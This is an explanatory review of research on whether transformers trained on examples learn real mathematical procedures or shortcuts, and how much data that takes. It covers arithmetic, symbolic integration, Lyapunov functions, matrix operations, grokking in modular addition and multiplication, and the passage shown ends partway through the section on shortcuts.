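# Can transformers learn mathematical procedures from examples, and how much data does it take?

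## What it means for a transformer to learn a mathematical procedure

A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Transformers are the basis of the large language models behind today's chatbots, but researchers also train small ones directly on mathematics, from adding whole numbers to integrating formulas. To learn addition, such a transformer receives problems with their answers, but no rules for adding, and training changes its parameters until its own answers match.

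A transformer trained on examples may learn a procedure, a fixed set of steps that gives the right answer for every valid input, as column addition does. It may instead learn a shortcut, a rule that works on inputs like the training examples but fails on other valid inputs. With either, it can score perfectly on an ordinary test, which is why researchers still disagree about what transformers learn from examples and how many they should need.

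### How a transformer turns a problem into an answer

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the whole transformer design in about 50 lines of pseudocode. The input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In arithmetic, a token is often a single digit or sign, so "478+256=" becomes eight tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.

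The lookup gives every 4 the same vector, whether it stands for four or four hundred. Most transformers therefore add a positional encoding, which represents each symbol's position in the sequence. Some encodings use one learned vector per position up to a maximum length, so the model has no vector for later positions. Others use a formula that can in principle extend to any position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions by a calculation called attention. The position at work produces a query vector q, and every position open to it produces a key vector k and a value vector v. Multiplying the query with each key gives a score, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

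weight of position t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector. The result is the weighted average of the value vectors, using these weights. For instance, a useful attention pattern for finding the units digit of 478 + 256 would put nearly all the weight on the 8 and the 6. After attention, a small network processes the vector at each position separately, and then the next layer begins.

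The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, usually the most likely one in arithmetic experiments, adds it to the end of the string and runs the network again on the longer string. A three-digit answer takes three runs, plus one for the symbol that marks the end.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A six-layer network performs six rounds of attention for each symbol it writes, whether the problem has three digits or three hundred. While producing a symbol, it cannot repeat a step until the work is finished, as an ordinary program can with a loop. But Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, point out that writing one symbol at a time creates a loop outside the network, because each symbol becomes input for producing the next.

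Written symbols also help with a second difficulty, described in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026). When each result depends on the one before, the model has to compute each one in a higher layer than the last, and a long chain runs out of layers. Some chains avoid this limit because they can be reduced to a single calculation. For the others, the model can write a result down and read it back in at the first layer. Intermediate results written out before the answer are called worked steps, a scratchpad or chain of thought. Training on problems and answers alone is called final-answer training.

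A recurrent network, an older design, reads symbols one at a time and carries forward an internal state of fixed size. It computes each new state from the old state and the current symbol, s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), using the same f at every step. If the digits of a sum arrive column by column from the right, the state only needs to hold the carry. A transformer keeps the whole string available and can recompute everything from it, so its design does not push it towards a single repeated step.

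Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the transformer processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct next tokens. A correct digit given probability 0.1 contributes a loss of about 2.3, while one given probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1. Gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities given to the correct tokens, parameters that predict the training answers equally well have an equally low loss, whether they implement a procedure, such as adding columns and carrying, or a shortcut.

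### Addition as a table of 200 entries

Column addition shows how small a procedure can be. For 478 + 256 it runs from right to left:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 and 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 734. Every row takes two digits and an incoming carry as inputs. There are 10 × 10 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so a table of 200 entries covers every column of any sum of two numbers. For example, the entry for 7, 5 and an incoming carry of 1 is "write 3, carry 1".

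There are 10^10 whole numbers of up to ten digits, counting zero, so there are 10^20 ordered pairs that could appear in a problem. A training set of a billion distinct pairs would include one in every hundred billion of these, so a learner that only stored answers could solve very few of the possible problems.

A learner that found the table, on the other hand, might need very little data. Each ten-digit problem uses ten entries, so if every digit is equally likely, it takes about 120 random problems on average for all 200 entries to appear. That is a low estimate, because it assumes an ideal learner that already knows the form of the solution. A real learner must also discover that digits pair up by column, that the carry moves left, and that the same table applies to every column. If it is trained only on final answers, it never sees the carries and has to infer them from the digits of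 the answer. Still, because 200 entries are so few compared with 10^20 possible problems, the amount of data a learner needs is evidence of what it learned. One that needs millions of sums has probably not been filling in one table of 200 entries.

The order in which a model writes the digits of a sum also matters. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) proves that a model that writes the leading digit first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start. For example, 444 + 555 = 999 but 445 + 555 = 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. A model that writes the units digit first needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry at each step.

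Column addition is only one correct way to add. The carry into any column can also be found directly from the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to exactly 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry. If they add up to less than 9, or if there is no such column, there is no carry. This rule works for all numbers and suits attention better than passing carries from column to column. So a transformer may have learned to add even if it does not use the method taught in school.

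### Three tests of success

The usual test is an in-distribution test, which uses unseen problems drawn from the training distribution, with the same sizes, formats and frequencies as the training problems. Lee and colleagues, for instance, draw test pairs at random from those they kept out of training. This rules out memorizing the answers, but not much else. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) explains that a random split scatters training problems over the whole range, so most test problems have a close neighbour in the training set and a model can succeed by interpolating between known answers. The paper also reports a test that withholds a solid block, every pair with both numbers from 32 to 95, which leaves a much larger gap to interpolate across.

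A harder test uses problems from a different source than the training data. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, generated integration problems in three ways. The first generates a random function and has a computer algebra system integrate it, discarding the failures. The second differentiates a random function and uses the derivative as the question. The third combines known integrals using integration by parts. All three produce correct pairs of functions and integrals, but the pairs look very different. Questions average 19 tokens and answers 50 with the algebra system, compared with 70 and 21 with differentiation. A model trained only on problems made by differentiation could learn to expect short answers, a pattern unrelated to integration. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) uses a source even further from the training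 data, testing a transformer trained on generated questions on 40 questions from British school exams.

Length generalisation means correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training, such as 20-digit sums after training on sums of up to 10 digits. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition that requires correct answers at every length, which no experiment can check in full. Zhou and colleagues treat success on longer problems as an indication that a model has learned the underlying algorithm. This is reasonable because the same 200 entries work for a sum of any length. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a shortcut, or it may add correctly at the training lengths but have no usable positional encoding for longer ones.

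A rule can pass an in-distribution test and still fail on longer problems. Suppose a model trained on numbers of up to three digits learns to drop any digits above the hundreds place, then add. This rule gives the right answer to every three-digit problem, so testing on unseen three-digit problems cannot expose it. But for 1,349 + 2,705 it gives 1,054 instead of 4,054. This example comes from *It Ain't That Bad* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which found the error in small transformers.

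A model can also be weak on cases that are rare in training. In an addition problem, an incoming carry passes through any column whose digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. A run of five such columns at a given place therefore occurs once in 100,000 problems, but longer numbers have more places where it can occur. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, describe the same effect in sorting. Short random lists seldom consist of neighbouring numbers. Longer lists from the same range are more crowded, and once a list includes every number in the range, every gap is 1. A model that confuses close neighbours would therefore make few errors at the training length but more on longer lists.

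How researchers score answers matters as much as which problems they choose. Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems on which every symbol of the answer is right. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets 82% of 20-digit answers and 37% of 100-digit answers entirely right. Exact match is the better test of whether a model has learned a procedure, because a procedure by definition gets every digit right, and a single wrong digit can put a sum off by billions.

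Even a perfect exact-match score is only an average over the problems sampled for the test. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that instead of training for low average error over a distribution, the field should adopt exact learning, which aims for low worst-case error over all inputs. This is equivalent to doing well on every possible distribution at once.

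Testing alone will not normally establish that a transformer has learned a procedure. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves this for tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as judging whether a proposed binary sum is right. Any t bits of the input can form 2^t patterns, and for each pattern there is a faulty function that agrees with the correct one everywhere except on some inputs with that pattern. A test problem contains only one pattern, so it can rule out at most one of these faulty functions. Ruling out all of them therefore takes at least 2^t problems, which is more than a trillion for t = 40. A transformer needs only one extra attention head (another attention calculation alongside the existing ones) and six extra numbers in each vector to be able to represent any of these functions.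 The theorem does not show that training tends to produce them, but it explains why some researchers look inside a trained network for its method instead of adding more test problems.

### What "data cost" can mean

The size of a training run can be measured in distinct examples, total examples seen, or training steps. A transformer that passes 24 times over a training set of 25 million distinct problems, in batches of 64, sees 600 million examples in about 9.4 million steps. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) train models at these sizes and distinguish the data budget, which counts distinct examples, from the training budget, which counts all examples seen, including repeats. Gatmiry and colleagues never reuse a batch. They draw 4,096 new lists at each of 60,000 steps, about 246 million in all, so their two budgets are practically equal.

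A model is more data-efficient the fewer distinct examples it needs to reach a stated accuracy. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measure this with the minimal sample size N*, the smallest training set with which a model meets a fixed standard of success on unseen problems. They search for N* by raising and lowering the size of the training set. At each size they train 15 versions of the model, one for each combination of three learning rates (the size of each parameter change) and five random starting points, and count the size as sufficient if the best version succeeds.

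Each run can take up to 250,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. A low N* can therefore involve many repeated passes over the same examples, and a high N* may partly reflect the step limit. N* is also an in-distribution measure, so the rule that ignores everything above the hundreds would satisfy it on three-digit sums.

### Three views and five questions

Some researchers argue that transformers learn real procedures, citing their success on hard tasks such as Lample and Charton's integrals, which could not be solved with memorized answers alone. Others support the same view by examining the internals of trained models, as *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) does in identifying an addition algorithm.

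A second group holds that transformers learn shortcuts, and György and colleagues argue that these result naturally from training for good average performance. On this view, a model scores well on in-distribution problems because they match familiar patterns, and its score should collapse when the problems change.

Ebrahimi and colleagues take a third view, that transformers can learn to answer correctly across the range they train on, but the data they need grows much faster with problem size than it does for recurrent networks. They suggest this is because transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length instead of one step that works for every length.

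The disagreement is about five questions. The first is whether the learned procedure still works on longer problems. More data may not help with this, since Yang and colleagues note that neither the number of examples nor the size of the model is often the deciding factor. The second is how much number format and the choice of examples change the data needed. If addition takes far fewer examples to learn when the units are written first, some of the data requirement comes from the notation rather than the transformer. The third is how much worked steps change what a model learns, given that they supply part of the procedure. The fourth is what can be proved about whether a transformer can express a procedure, learn it from examples and extend it to new lengths. The fifth is whether large pretrained models need less data overall or only used that data earlier, when they were trained on enormous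 amounts of text.

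## The case that transformers learn real mathematical procedures

Much of the evidence that transformers learn real procedures comes from François Charton, who was at Meta when most of this work appeared, and his co-authors. They trained transformers on problems such as integrals and matrix inverses. Other researchers examined the internals of small trained networks and found a working algorithm. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2024. Later work has retested parts of it and narrowed some of the claims.

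### Integration as translation

In 2019, Lample and Charton treated integration as a translation problem, with a function as the original sentence and its integral as the translation. To turn formulas into sequences, they represented each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and their arguments below. They then wrote each operator before its arguments, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes "+ 2 × 3 + 5 2". This prefix notation needs no brackets because each operator takes a fixed number of arguments.

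The formulas had up to 15 operators, drawn from the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as the square root, logarithm and sine. Each branch ended in x or a nonzero whole number from −5 to 5. These rules allow more than 10^33 different formulas with 15 operators, before simplification. The training sets held 80 million pairs.

Each of the three generators missed some problems that another could produce. The forward generator, which integrates random functions, supplied 20 million pairs, but only for functions that the algebra program SymPy could integrate. The backward generator, which differentiates random functions, supplied 40 million pairs, but it almost never produces a simple problem such as integrating x³ sin(x), because the answer takes 15 operators to write and a random generator is very unlikely to generate it.

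The third generator produced 20 million pairs using integration by parts. If f and g are the derivatives of F and G, then ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. For example, if F = x and G = sin(x), then fG is sin(x), whose integral is −cos(x), so the integral of x cos(x) is x sin(x) + cos(x). The generator adds each new integral to its collection and can use it to find others.

With one answer per problem, six-layer transformers solved 93.6% of unseen forward problems, 98.4% of backward problems and 96.8% of by-parts problems. Differentiating an answer shows whether it is right, so Lample and Charton also had the model generate 50 candidate answers and counted a problem as solved if any was right. On 500 backward problems, the commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% when given 30 seconds per problem, while the transformer solved 98.4% with its first answer.

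The scores fell sharply when the training and test problems came from different generators. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 50 candidates per problem.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

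The model trained on forward problems did well on by-parts problems, which also have short questions and longer answers, but badly on backward problems, which have long questions and shorter answers. Lample and Charton concluded that the model trained on backward data had learned to expect short answers.

The forward-trained model's score of 17.2% on the backward test is less poor than it looks, because SymPy, which supplied all the answers in the model's training set, solved only 30% of that test. The model also integrated some functions that SymPy could not, such as x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1, whose integral is x² tan(x) + x. It had therefore learned something that applies beyond the problems SymPy can solve.

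### What the critics found

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work within weeks in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019). He called the result impressive but the comparison with Mathematica lopsided. Every problem in the comparison came from the backward generator, which turns short formulas into very long expressions to integrate. The test therefore showed that the transformer is very good at finding a short integral for a long expression when one exists, a task that makers of algebra software had little reason to care about. Most complicated functions have no integral that can be written with ordinary functions. For these functions, Mathematica normally stops without an answer or runs out of time, while the transformer always produces an answer, which must be wrong.

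Davis also found problems that neither the backward nor the by-parts generator could produce. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) always equals 1, so its integral is x, but a solver has to simplify the function before integrating it. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify first and could not have solved such problems. Davis thought this would be easy to fix. A subtler worry was that the model might have learned to read the integral from the order of the factors, because a program for differentiating f(g(h(x))) writes the three factors of the answer in a fixed order. Davis knew of no test of this.

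The review's best-known line compares the model to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", one who has learned no rules but has looked at 80 million examples. *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020) grants that the model may not be the best student but calls it "more dedicated and adaptable than the worst".

A later paper, *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), discusses an analysis that replaced every coefficient with the same placeholder, and questions whether randomly splitting such similar formulas keeps the test set independent of the training set. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) repeats the concern and adds that the comparison with commercial software counted timeouts and wrong answers as the same kind of failure.

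Davis argued mostly from the design of the experiment, whereas Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, looked for problems that the published model could not solve, using the version trained on all three kinds of data. They started with elementary functions with coefficients up to 100, which covers 99.4% of the positive integers in a sample of the training data. The model never failed on k₁x or k₁ ln(k₂x), but its first answer was wrong for 28% of functions of the form k₁ cos(k₂x) and 45% of the form k₁x⁴². It integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it gave sin(83x)/17 instead of 17 sin(83x)/83.

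In errors like this one, the model gets the form of the integral right but the coefficient in front wrong. Integrating k₁ ln(k₂x) only requires copying the coefficients into a template, while integrating the cosine requires dividing one coefficient by the other and reducing the fraction. In the slides for a later talk, *Problem solving as a translation task*, Charton reports that a transformer trained on examples cannot learn to reduce a fraction to lowest terms. Some of the weakness may therefore be in arithmetic rather than calculus.

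That does not explain the failures with sums. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so anyone who can integrate two functions can integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues took powers of x that the model integrated correctly and added them in pairs, and the model's first answer was wrong for 85% of the pairs. It could integrate x^209 and x^764 separately, but for x^209 + x^764 it answered x^205/205. When they added up problems from the model's validation set, keeping the total length within the training range, it failed on 15% of sums of two and 79% of sums of four.

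Checking more candidate answers fixed many of the failures on single functions but left most of those on sums of powers. With 50 candidates instead of one, the failure rate on k₁x⁴² fell from 45% to zero, while on sums of two powers it fell only from 85% to 71%. On functions of the form k₁e^(k₂x) where none of the top 500 candidates was right, the model still gave its first answer an average probability of 0.94. The failure rate also rose with formula length, from 1.6% within the training range of 15 operators to 59% at 35 operators.

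The sum rule is one of the first steps in any integration procedure, and it applies to any functions. A model that can integrate functions separately but fails on their sum has not learned integration as a procedure, even if its test score is high. It has still learned a considerable amount, because it could not score 98% on backward problems averaging 70 symbols by memorizing answers or using a table of standard forms.

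### Lyapunov functions

The generator problem came up again in 2024, in a task with no known general procedure to imitate. A system of differential equations describes how quantities change over time, such as the positions of planets. The system is stable if it stays close to its resting point whenever it starts close enough. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that a system ẋ = f(x) is stable if there is a function V that behaves like height in a bowl. V must be zero at the resting point, be positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase as the system moves (∇V · f ≤ 0). For the system ẋ = −x, ẏ = −y, the function V = x² + y² works because it changes at the rate −2x² − 2y², which is never positive.

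Checking a proposed V is often feasible, but nobody has a general method for finding one. Existing software, such as SOSTOOLS, handles small polynomial systems by looking for a V built from sums of squares. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) therefore chose V first and then built a system to fit it.

To do that, the generator started with −∇V, which points straight downhill, multiplied each component by a random factor that is never negative, and added random motion at right angles to the slope, along which V does not change. For V = x² + y², that sideways motion is any multiple of (−y, x), which circles the bowl at constant height. Simplifying the equations then hid most traces of how the generator had built them. Setting f = −∇V would have been easier, but a model could then have recovered V by ordinary integration.

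A transformer trained on a million such polynomial systems found a valid V for 99% of unseen ones with a single answer. A more telling test used a forward test set of random systems that the conventional software could solve. With 50 candidate answers per system, the model solved 73% of them, compared with 27.5% for the backward-trained integration model on forward problems. Alfarano and colleagues point out that a model that had only learned to reverse the generator would have scored close to zero.

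On a related task, in which V may also be zero away from the resting point, the model scored only 35%. Adding 300 solved examples of this task to the million in the training set raised that to 89%, and raised the score on ordinary forward problems from 73% to 83%. So the first model already had most of what it needed for the related task. But a model that had learned a general procedure for finding V would not gain ten points on forward problems from 300 examples of a related task, which suggests that this model's guesses depended on what typical solutions looked like.

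The best model found a V for 11.8% of random polynomial systems with two or three equations, which were not selected for having a known solution. A version of the conventional software found one for 1.1%, and the best of the other neural tools for 4.3%. The highest possible score is unknown, because nobody knows how many of these systems are stable. A second model, also trained on non-polynomial systems, solved 12.7% of random non-polynomial systems, for which no algorithm is known. Alfarano and colleagues suggest that the transformer has a kind of "super-intuition", and do not claim that it reasons.

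The transformer compared less well in a retest two years later. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, gave it and several rivals 300 seconds for each system. On 109 problems from published work on control engineering, the transformer solved 38% and SOSTOOLS 62%. On 400 generated polynomial systems, it solved 81 and SOSTOOLS 174. The control problems required only a V that works in a stated region, while the transformer had trained on functions valid everywhere, which may account for some of the gap on that test.

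Fu and colleagues then kept the terms in the transformer's answers but replaced its coefficients with ones calculated by numerical optimization. This raised the number of generated systems solved from 141 to 263 out of 600. In many of its failures, then, the transformer had chosen usable terms but given them the wrong coefficients, much as the integration model did with 17 cos(83x). In Fu and colleagues' own system, SLyM, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 30,000 known pairs proposes the terms, and an optimizer calculates the coefficients. SLyM solves 84% of the control problems.

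Some pretrained transformers also depend on their training distribution in symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) compares pretrained transformers with PySR, a search program that needs no pretraining. PySR recovered formulas at about the same rate wherever the data points lay. Two of the transformers, NeSymReS and SymFormer, recovered markedly fewer as the points moved out of the range used in pretraining. Even for y = x², both were highly sensitive to shifting or rescaling the inputs.

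### Matrices and the choice of training examples

Charton (2021) responded directly to the charge of brittleness in *Linear algebra with transformers*, training small transformers on nine operations on matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The questions were random matrices, and the answers came from a standard numerical library. The models trained on these examples alone, with no built-in knowledge of linear algebra. Except in simple copying tasks, an answer counted as correct if it was within a set tolerance, from 0.5% to 5%, so these scores measure approximate accuracy, which is easier to achieve than an exact match.

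One of the harder tasks was finding eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix stretches space by fixed factors, called eigenvalues, along certain perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches by 3 along the direction (1, 1) and by 1 along (1, −1). Software usually finds eigenvalues by repeated approximation, yet the transformers predicted them to within 5% for every 5×5 and 8×8 test matrix. At a tolerance of 0.5%, the best transformer succeeded on only 31% of the 8×8 matrices.

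Charton's models struggled with larger matrices when trained on one size at a time. For 10×10 matrices, the best model reached only 25% accuracy after 360 million examples. But models trained on a mixture of sizes from 5×5 to 15×15 reached 100% at the same 5% tolerance. Training on small matrices evidently helped with large ones, which would be surprising if each size required its own unrelated solution.

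The most important result was that a model's ability to generalise depended on the matrices it was trained on. The obvious default is to train on symmetric matrices whose entries are independent random numbers. Their eigenvalues follow a semicircle-shaped distribution, centred on zero and with no extreme values. The 2021 paper reported that models trained on these matrices did not generalise to matrices with other eigenvalue distributions. Models did generalise when trained on matrices whose eigenvalues follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and a long tail of large values. *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) extended the comparison to seven families of matrices. A model trained on the default matrices scored 100% on similar 5×5 matrices but between 0% and 5% on the three families with only positive eigenvalues. A model trained on Laplace matrices scored 100%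 on all seven families.

Models also learned faster from Laplace matrices. To reach 99% on the default matrices, a model needed 3.6 million examples if it trained on them and 2.7 million if it trained on Laplace ones. For 8×8 matrices, a model trained on Laplace matrices reached 99% after 13.2 million examples, while one trained on the default matrices had reached only 0.5% after 36 million. In matrix inversion, models trained on a set with few hard-to-invert matrices generalised about as well as those trained on the Laplace set. This counts against one explanation Charton considered, that robust training sets simply contain more of the difficult cases. Why some training sets work so much better remains open.

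Only about 0.4% of the 8×8 training matrices in the successful runs had all positive eigenvalues, yet the models did very well on test sets made up entirely of such matrices. Charton concluded from this that transformers do not merely interpolate between memorized examples. But 0.4% of 36 million is still about 140,000 examples, and in the Lyapunov experiments a few hundred made a large difference. Models trained only on matrices with positive eigenvalues scored 5% or less on families centred on zero. The experiments therefore show that the learned method works well across the range the training set covers, including cases that are rare in it, but not that it works outside that range.

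A second finding was that wrong answers usually still contained accurate eigenvalues. Charton trained a model to diagonalise 5×5 matrices, which means finding both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors. It succeeded on 92% of 50,000 test matrices. The eigenvalues were within 1% in 99.9% of all cases, and in 98.9% the rows and columns of the eigenvector matrix had length 1, as theory requires. Almost every failure came from eigenvectors that were not quite perpendicular to each other. A model for 6×6 matrices succeeded on only 43%, yet its eigenvalues were within 1% in 99.6% of cases.

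Results for matrix inversion were similar. The test multiplied the predicted inverse by the original matrix and checked whether the product was close to the identity matrix. 89% of predictions passed, but 98.2% were within 5% of the true inverse. The predictions that failed the test were mainly for matrices with a high condition number, a measure of how much a matrix magnifies small errors. The condition number averaged 16 for successes and 640 for failures, and a cut-off at 62 predicted success or failure in 98% of cases without running the model.

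The correct eigenvalues are stronger evidence than the vectors of length 1. Every training answer contained vectors of length 1, so a model could learn to produce them regardless of the matrix it was given. The eigenvalues differ from matrix to matrix, so getting them right even in failed answers shows that the model had learned a real calculation as part of the task. Charton took this as proof that transformers remain "roughly right" when they fail. That is true of these matrices, where a small error leaves an answer close to correct, but it does not describe x^205/205 as an answer for the integral of x^209 + x^764.

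### An algorithm inside the network

The experiments described so far use a model's answers to infer what it learned. For modular addition, researchers could also work out the method from the network's parameters. Modular addition works like a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. With the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems.

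The work began with *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table, with each number written as a single symbol rather than as digits. In modular division with 97 numbers, a model trained on half the table answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but was still close to guessing on unseen problems. It took nearly a million steps to answer those almost perfectly too, a delay they called grokking. Training on less of the table made the delay much longer. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, sharply reduced the amount of data needed.

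Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition with 113 numbers, about 3,830 problems, using strong weight decay. The network turned addition into rotation. Picture the number a as an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far the angle turns for each step from one number to the next. The calculation then has three stages:

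1. The lookup table converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the small network after it combine these, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which it assembles from the cosine and sine of w(a+b) and of wc.

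The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. The wrap-around needs no separate step because angles repeat after a full turn.

One value of k is enough in principle, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the results. For k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

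Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network. When they removed the five frequencies it used, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, its performance improved slightly. They also found that the algorithm began to form soon after the network had memorized the training problems, and grew steadily while accuracy on unseen problems was still low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers, so the sudden improvement seen in grokking follows a period of gradual learning.

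*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why a network would replace memorized answers that already work. In this account, the network can fit the training problems with either a memorizing circuit or a general one, a circuit being a group of parameters that does one job. Weight decay favours whichever produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. A memorizing circuit needs larger parameters with every additional training example, while a general circuit's parameters can stay the same size. At the critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient. Training favours memorizing below this size and the general method above it, though the general method may take a long time to form.

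The theory made an untested prediction that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if training continues on a set below the critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this and found that accuracy on unseen problems collapsed, an effect they called ungrokking. With training sets near the critical size, they also found networks that settled at partial accuracy. As the theory had also predicted, changing the strength of weight decay did not move the threshold.

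A transformer may need more examples than a procedure seems to require. One row of the table, 113 problems that all add the same nonzero number, would be enough for an ideal learner that knew the symbols followed some form of clock arithmetic. It could follow the row from symbol to symbol until it had them all in order. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied trained on about 34 times as many problems. On Varma and colleagues' account, much of the extra data serves to make memorizing less efficient, because the network settles on the general method only when that method fits the training set more efficiently.

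Modular addition is the clearest case of a transformer learning a procedure. The network trained on 30% of the addition table and answered the rest. Someone who memorized that 30% and knew that a + b equals b + a could answer only about 30% of the remaining problems. The network learned a real algorithm that nobody programmed in. The table is also small enough to test the network on every problem, so its accuracy doesn't have to be estimated from a sample.

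But the test could cover every case only because the problem is small. The network has one vector for each of the 113 numbers and none for any other, so it can't be tested on longer problems. It also never had to line up digits or carry across an unknown number of columns. The result shows that gradient descent can find an exact rule for a fixed, finite table, given enough of the table and enough training, but not that a transformer trained on ten-digit sums will find a rule that also works for twenty digits.

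Charton's slides report a 2023 particle physics project that used larger tables, in which each string of letters corresponds to a whole number, usually zero. For strings of 12 letters, a model trained on 600,000 examples, 6% of the total, predicted whether unseen numbers were zero with 99.97% accuracy. A second model, trained on a million nonzero examples, predicted the numbers themselves with 98% accuracy. In another experiment, a model predicted such a number from 66 related numbers in the table for shorter strings, and was right 98.1% of the time. Charton says that a function connecting them certainly exists but that nobody knows what it is. The predictions can still help a physicist with a half-finished table, but here too, without the algorithm, nobody can tell whether the model would be right on longer strings.

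## The case that transformers learn shortcuts instead

Sceptics accept that transformers score well on problems like their training examples, but doubt that this shows they have learned a procedure. In *Math is hard* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a language model is "generalizing by similarity", doing well on problems in or near its training set without ever forming an abstract rule for multiplication. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker made nearly the same argument about English verbs in the early 1990s. Children may learn irregular past tenses such as "sang" by their resemblance to others, but they can add "-ed" to a verb that resembles nothing they have heard. Marcus thought the neural networks of the time could not learn such rules, and he thinks the same of today's.

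In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) turned this suspicion into two testable claims. The first is that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces in their training data. The second is that small errors build up so quickly that long calculations fail.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Dziri and colleagues draw a calculation as a graph. Each node holds a value, and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the starting nodes hold the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so one new node holds the written digit 3 and another holds the carry 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding the carry gives 34, and joining this to the 3 gives 343. The depth of the graph is the number of steps on its longest path, and its width reflects how many values the solver must track at once. Longer numbers increase both.

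A model that has learned the procedure can compute any node in the graph from the nodes that feed into it. A pattern matcher instead recognises a larger piece of the graph and recalls its result, so it fails on pieces it hasn't seen before.

To test whether a transformer learns the procedure for multiplication or a shortcut, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The training data was about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers, in sizes up to four digits by two. GPT-3's accuracy was almost perfect on unseen problems of the sizes in its training set but fell sharply on larger ones. A version trained on written-out long multiplication, up to three digits by two, was also near-perfect within its training range and failed outside it. Extending training on the final-answer data to 420,000 steps, or about 60 passes at a cost of $50,000,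 produced no sign of grokking.

GPT-3's difficulty might have come from how it splits numbers into tokens. Dziri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four. It still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems. Those are within the training range, so the model failed to learn multiplication at all, rather than learning a shortcut that breaks on larger numbers. The mix of sizes may also have contributed, because three-by-three problems make up only about 1% of all problems up to four by four.

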